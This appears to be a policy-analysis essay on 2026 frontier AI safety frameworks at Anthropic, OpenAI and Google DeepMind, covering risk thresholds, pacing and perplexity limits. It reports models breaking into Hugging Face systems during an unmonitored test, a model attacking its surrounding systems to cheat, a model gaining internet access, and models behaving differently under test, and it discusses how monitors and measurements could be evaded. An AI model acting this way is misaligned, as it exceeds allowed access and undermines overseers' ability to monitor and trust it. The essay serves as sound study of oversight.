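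Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

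The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic could block publication or redact any of their text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its review. If anything, this arrangement should have made them gentler, which makes their criticisms more credible.

A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities has an expiry date, because capabilities are what developers are working to increase. For sabotage to cause a catastrophe, a model has to have a harmful goal, be able to act on it unnoticed, and get past the safeguards. As a rough approximation, the risk is the product of the three probabilities:

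risk = P(harmful goal) × P(able to act unnoticed) × P(safeguards fail)

If the three probabilities were, for illustration, 5 percent, 1 percent and 50 percent, the risk would be 0.025 percent. If a later model's chance of being able to act unnoticed rose from 1 percent to 50 percent and nothing else changed, the risk would be 1.25 percent, or fifty times as high, even though Anthropic had become no more careless. To bring the risk back down, the other two probabilities would have to fall.

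The August report gives some idea of how much they could contribute. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that its models had severe hidden misalignment across all kinds of situations. But if one did, Anthropic thought catastrophic harm was only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". So once a model can act covertly, the case depends mostly on the claim that it has no such goals, which is the part METR's reviewers found far from adequate.

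It is uncertain how soon that will be, because METR's time horizons measure long technical tasks, not subterfuge. But they do show how quickly a conclusion based on capabilities can become outdated. At the rate METR measured in November, horizons would have nearly doubled between 15 July, the date the August report describes, and the publication of the review. They would have more than quadrupled by the end of February 2027, the month in which Anthropic's next Risk Report is due.

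A finding of low risk would be more useful if it came with the conditions that would make it false. Anthropic could name the test results that would undermine its claim about covert capabilities and estimate when a model might reach them. Staff would then know how long they had to improve the monitoring, and reviewers could check whether the old argument still covered a new model.

### Anthropic decides that it has met the threshold

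METR separately reviewed the August report's section on automated research and published its review on 5 November, after its staff had seen extensive internal data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to signal that research is speeding up before the results become dangerous.

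Anthropic changed its position within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the documents for the company's planned share sale. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic had warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. On 10 November, it filed a second amendment stating that it had met the threshold. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

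The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects. OpenAI's lagging indicator, which requires several months of sustained acceleration, would not have allowed such an early decision.

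The Roadmap's forecast was fairly accurate. Anthropic had called automated or dramatically accelerated research plausible from early 2027, and it declared the threshold met a couple of months before that, based on future models. Its preparations were less well timed, since all five goals still open in October had target dates after 10 November, and the main security project was not due for almost another eight months.

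The decision also changes the standard of evidence that Anthropic recommends. At this threshold, it advises the industry to consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence about their own safety, because they may have done much of the research behind it. A simple argument that the models are not capable enough would no longer suffice.

The policy's formal consequences are more limited because they depend on a specific model crossing the threshold. When a Risk Report covers such a model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version and ask for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic does not have to do this as long as it believes that Mythos 5.2 and its other current models fall short, even though it has told investors that it has passed the threshold.

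## 2026: warning time before critical thresholds at OpenAI and Google

Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met in November 2026 based on what it expected from future models. OpenAI had much less notice of the most serious threshold it has faced so far. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the company had put off specifying the safeguards for it.

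### From High to Critical in six months

OpenAI anticipated that its models would reach the lower level, High, based on their scores in capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for programming, scored 76 percent in November. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published by OpenAI on 10 December 2025, says the company expected the rise to continue and was already planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High about two months later, in February 2026.

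The same scores were a poor guide to what would come after High. Between August and November, the odds of success rose 8.6-fold, from 0.37 to 3.17. Another rise of that size would bring the score to 96 percent, leaving little room to distinguish between strong models. OpenAI needed harder tests to measure how far away Critical was.

A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

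| Level | Ability (either one is enough) | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws, so that attackers can work at a larger scale | Strong security, protection against misuse before release, and protection against misaligned models before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| Critical | Finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

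OpenAI's High and Critical levels are closer together than their names suggest. In December, OpenAI described High models as able either to develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins. A model that can develop such exploits has much of the capability that Critical requires. To reach Critical, it would still have to develop them across many critical systems and without human help, but AI agents have been improving quickly at working alone.

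| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI plans as though each new model could reach High | |
| February 2026 | It releases the first model it treats as High | About 2 months |
| 7 August | It announces that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra | About 6 months |
| 18 August | It announces new training controls and changes to the framework | 11 days |
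| 28 August | It restarts a large training run | 10 days |
| 1 September | It designates Astra as Critical | 4 days |

The gap between the first High model and Astra was about as long as the six-month forecast in OpenAI's 2023 cyberattack scenario, but OpenAI acted on test results that were only days old. Any private forecasts it may have made did not lead it to publish a standard for Critical safeguards in time.

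### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out Critical capability to being convinced of it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra managed to run code of its choosing much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, while producing far less text. It also discovered and used two zero-day flaws that were not part of the test.

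Experts then directed tests against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

These results are impressive, but OpenAI described attacks on only one browser, a component of another and one operating system, while the first route to Critical requires exploits in "many" critical systems. OpenAI published little about the second route, in which a model devises a new kind of attack from a general goal. The company probably has evidence it cannot publish without helping attackers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra clearly met the definition or came close enough for OpenAI to prefer caution.

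The uncertainty did little harm because OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August, before it had a firm answer. This was the kind of rule-out judgement developers had made for biology in 2025. The 25 days would have mattered much more if OpenAI had waited for proof.

### What OpenAI had specified in advance

Besides the halt, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. These safeguards must work against both malicious people and misaligned models.

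OpenAI's framework did not describe the standard that Critical safeguards had to meet. The company expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Sixteen months later, it designated Astra as Critical under the 2025 definition but had not yet made the update.

OpenAI made many of the practical decisions in August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for model weights, and monitoring of all uses of Astra as an agent. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) describes this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

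OpenAI slowed work on Astra, but its framework requires a halt for a Critical model. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluation had met the new requirements and was continuing, while a significant number of jobs remained paused. OpenAI could argue that the halt did not formally apply because it had not yet designated Astra as Critical. It could also point out that the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified stricter safeguards, and that it had begun specifying them on the day it announced its concern.

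The second defence exposes a weakness in the rule. If a company can write its own standard after the alarm, it can end the halt as soon as the standard is finished, and it will be writing under pressure to release a delayed product. Requiring sufficient safeguards is a better protection, though OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are sufficient, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee.

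A break-in in July also shaped the response. Constantin reports that OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was not monitoring because it had underestimated what the models could do. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical designation. The longest part of the pause was therefore over before the rule for Critical models formally applied.

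#### How strong the new safeguards were

When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it also judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰), so OpenAI also uses separate classifiers, watches for abuse across conversations and limits who can use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

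Astra also behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when nobody was trying to misuse it. OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, though a model may behave differently if the situation looks like a test.

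OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A capable model could therefore act for about an hour before being paused, which is a long time for software that can find and exploit flaws by itself.

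OpenAI prepared Astra for release within weeks of its first warning, whereas Anthropic had once expected ASL-4 security to take years. Anthropic aimed to stop theft by governments, while most of OpenAI's new measures limit what users and the model itself can do. The difference in timing still shows how much lead time depends on the standard a company chooses, and a company that sets its standard after the warning can choose one it can meet quickly.

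### The promised new framework

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. Constantin describes this as a rewrite. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December, although it has published parts of what one might contain.

On 28 September, OpenAI set out guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power companies already produce them. The guidelines for reinforcement learning runs cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

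A safety case for a training run could catch dangers that a test before release would miss, but it also depends on an assumption about timelines. Before the run, the developer can test only the model it has, so it must predict what the model will be able to do by the end. This is harder when the run is longer or progress is faster. Dividing the run into stages, with a new test and an updated safety case at each one, would shorten the period each prediction has to cover.

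OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. It requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone or something must first notice the problem. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

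These measures depend less on forecasts than a capability threshold does, because they apply to every frontier model. But OpenAI has not yet combined them into a public standard for what a Critical model must have before development can continue. If its next model reaches Critical in another category, such as self-improvement, the published framework still calls for a halt to development until OpenAI writes that standard.

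### Google DeepMind's earlier alarm

Google DeepMind approached the same problem in April 2026 by adding Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. These lower levels are meant to start assessment before a model reaches a critical capability level.

In 2024, Google DeepMind planned to base its early warnings on a compute margin. A warning level based on ability has the advantage of also covering gains from fine-tuning or better tools, which can happen without any increase in training compute. But converting that level into months of warning requires knowing how far it is from the critical level and how fast models are improving.

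For example, suppose that a critical level is the ability to complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. A company tests every three months, needs one month for testing and six to build safeguards, so it wants ten months of warning. If time horizons double every *d* months, it should put the lower level at

40 / 2^(10/*d*) hours

With a doubling time of seven months, METR's original estimate, the lower level is about 15 hours. With the 3.6 months that METR measured in November 2026, it is less than 6 hours. If a company set the lower level at 15 hours and progress then sped up to the newer rate, it would have only about five months between the two levels. If three of those months passed between tests and testing took another month, the company would have about one month left to build safeguards. Tracked levels therefore need regular revision too.

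OpenAI's High level can serve as a similar alarm, but reaching it has different consequences:

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm before the critical level | The High level, or a forecast that a model will reach Critical | A Tracked Capability Level |
| What the alarm starts | Safeguards for High, and work on safeguards for Critical if a model seems likely to reach it | Assessment |
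| Warning | About six months in the cyber case | Depends on the gap between the two levels |

Google DeepMind can set a tracked level quite low, because starting an assessment is much less burdensome than restricting a product. A low level should give it earlier information. OpenAI's High threshold triggers compulsory safeguards, some of which remain useful at Critical, but the burden of applying them gives the company a reason not to set High too low.

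About six months after its first High model, OpenAI still had no published standard for Critical, so more warning would not by itself have solved its problem. Google DeepMind's lower levels will help most if reaching one also requires staff to plan the safeguards for the next and have them ready by a set date.

### Letting safeguards set the pace

Developers use thresholds, buffers and early alarms to fit safety work into the time available, taking the speed of progress as given. In 2026, they began to discuss slowing development instead, until safeguards are ready. By August, the leading companies had settled on the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

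If every developer waited for protections to be in place before building a dangerous ability, nobody would need to predict when that ability would arrive, but getting everyone to wait is difficult. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared limits among developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argued that government measures that change incentives and help with monitoring should accompany agreements among developers, and promised detailed proposals soon.

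Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a more specific proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be dangerous, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

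The proposal resembles the original if-then rule, but its limits apply to the whole industry. It also addresses the problem of careless competitors, which Anthropic had cited in February when it gave up its general promise to pause. The companies have not yet agreed on a method. Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that the company will find pacing difficult and that getting all the leading developers to agree on it will be even harder.

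A shared limit also needs a shared measure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI suggested perplexity, which was Pachocki's idea.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. Evaluators look up the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came. For *n* words with probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*,

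perplexity = (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

Take the phrase "rain fell all night" and two imaginary models:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| fell | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| all | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| night | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All four multiplied | 1/256 | 1/64 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2.8 |

A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the correct word a probability of 100% would score 1. Real models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.

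Perplexity has some advantages as a basis for shared limits. Measuring it takes little compute and can be done at any point in training. It reflects better algorithms and data as well as more compute, so a limit based on it does not go out of date the way the EU's fixed limit on training compute does. It also tends to improve smoothly. The prediction error that researchers have long plotted against training compute is the logarithm of perplexity, so a developer could use smaller models to estimate when a planned run would reach a limit. That would give staff weeks or months of warning before the run began.

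### Could perplexity trigger a threshold?

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

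The first objection is the most serious for a safety threshold. Models learn to predict text mainly in the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning then teaches them to solve problems and act as agents, which can make them much more capable without making them better at predicting ordinary text. Anthropic guessed in 2024 that improvements after the first stage give a threefold gain each year. If a limit on perplexity stopped all other progress, effective compute would still triple every year by this rough estimate. A sixfold safety buffer would then last about 20 months, compared with 6 months at Anthropic's full estimate of growth.

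That estimate is optimistic because it assumes developers would not change the rest of their work. Kaplan expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the limit would not constrain them. Reinforcement learning is also the stage where models learn to exploit flaws in how they are graded, and OpenAI now wants safety documentation for that stage. A badly chosen limit could therefore shift work from a fairly predictable part of training to one that developers find harder to control.

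OpenAI's cyber scores suggest that a perplexity limit could miss a danger. The scores rose from 27 to 76 percent in three months, between two models in the GPT-5 family. The rise probably came more from later training and better tool use than from better text prediction, so a developer relying on perplexity alone might have noticed little change.

A developer could game perplexity measurements by altering the model's output probabilities. Suppose prediction error falls by 3.5 percent each time training compute doubles, so that a fourfold increase in compute lowers a perplexity of 4 to about 3.64. The developer could hide this drop by cutting every output probability by 9 percent and spreading the removed probability evenly over all possible words. The measured perplexity would return to about 4, but the model would rank the words in the same order and be just as useful. Inspectors could prevent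 this particular trick by measuring the original model themselves, which requires access to its weights or to a trusted copy.

They would also have to use new, secret text. If a model with a perplexity of 4 had memorised a tenth of the test passage, its score would fall to about 3.5, and it would appear to have improved more than it would from a fourfold increase in compute. Companies also divide words into pieces differently. If one model divided "rain fell all night" into eight pieces instead of four and gave the whole phrase the same probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4. Scoring each character instead of each piece would make the results comparable.

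Even a perfect measurement would not determine where to set the limit. Altman and Brockman want to restrict how far AI exceeds people, but a perplexity score alone does not show whether a model can outwit its overseers or attack well-defended computers. Developers would have to find the relevant score by testing models for those abilities, and it would change whenever training methods did. By the time they had enough examples to link a score to a dangerous ability, at least one model would already have that ability.

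Perplexity would be more useful for deciding when to run such tests. Developers could agree to run a full assessment whenever perplexity fell by as much as a fourfold increase in compute would lower it, as Anthropic once promised to do with effective compute. They would need a second trigger for reinforcement learning, such as the amount of compute used for it or a rise in scores on long tasks. Permission to continue would still depend on direct tests of dangerous abilities and on safeguards the developers had specified before those tests began.
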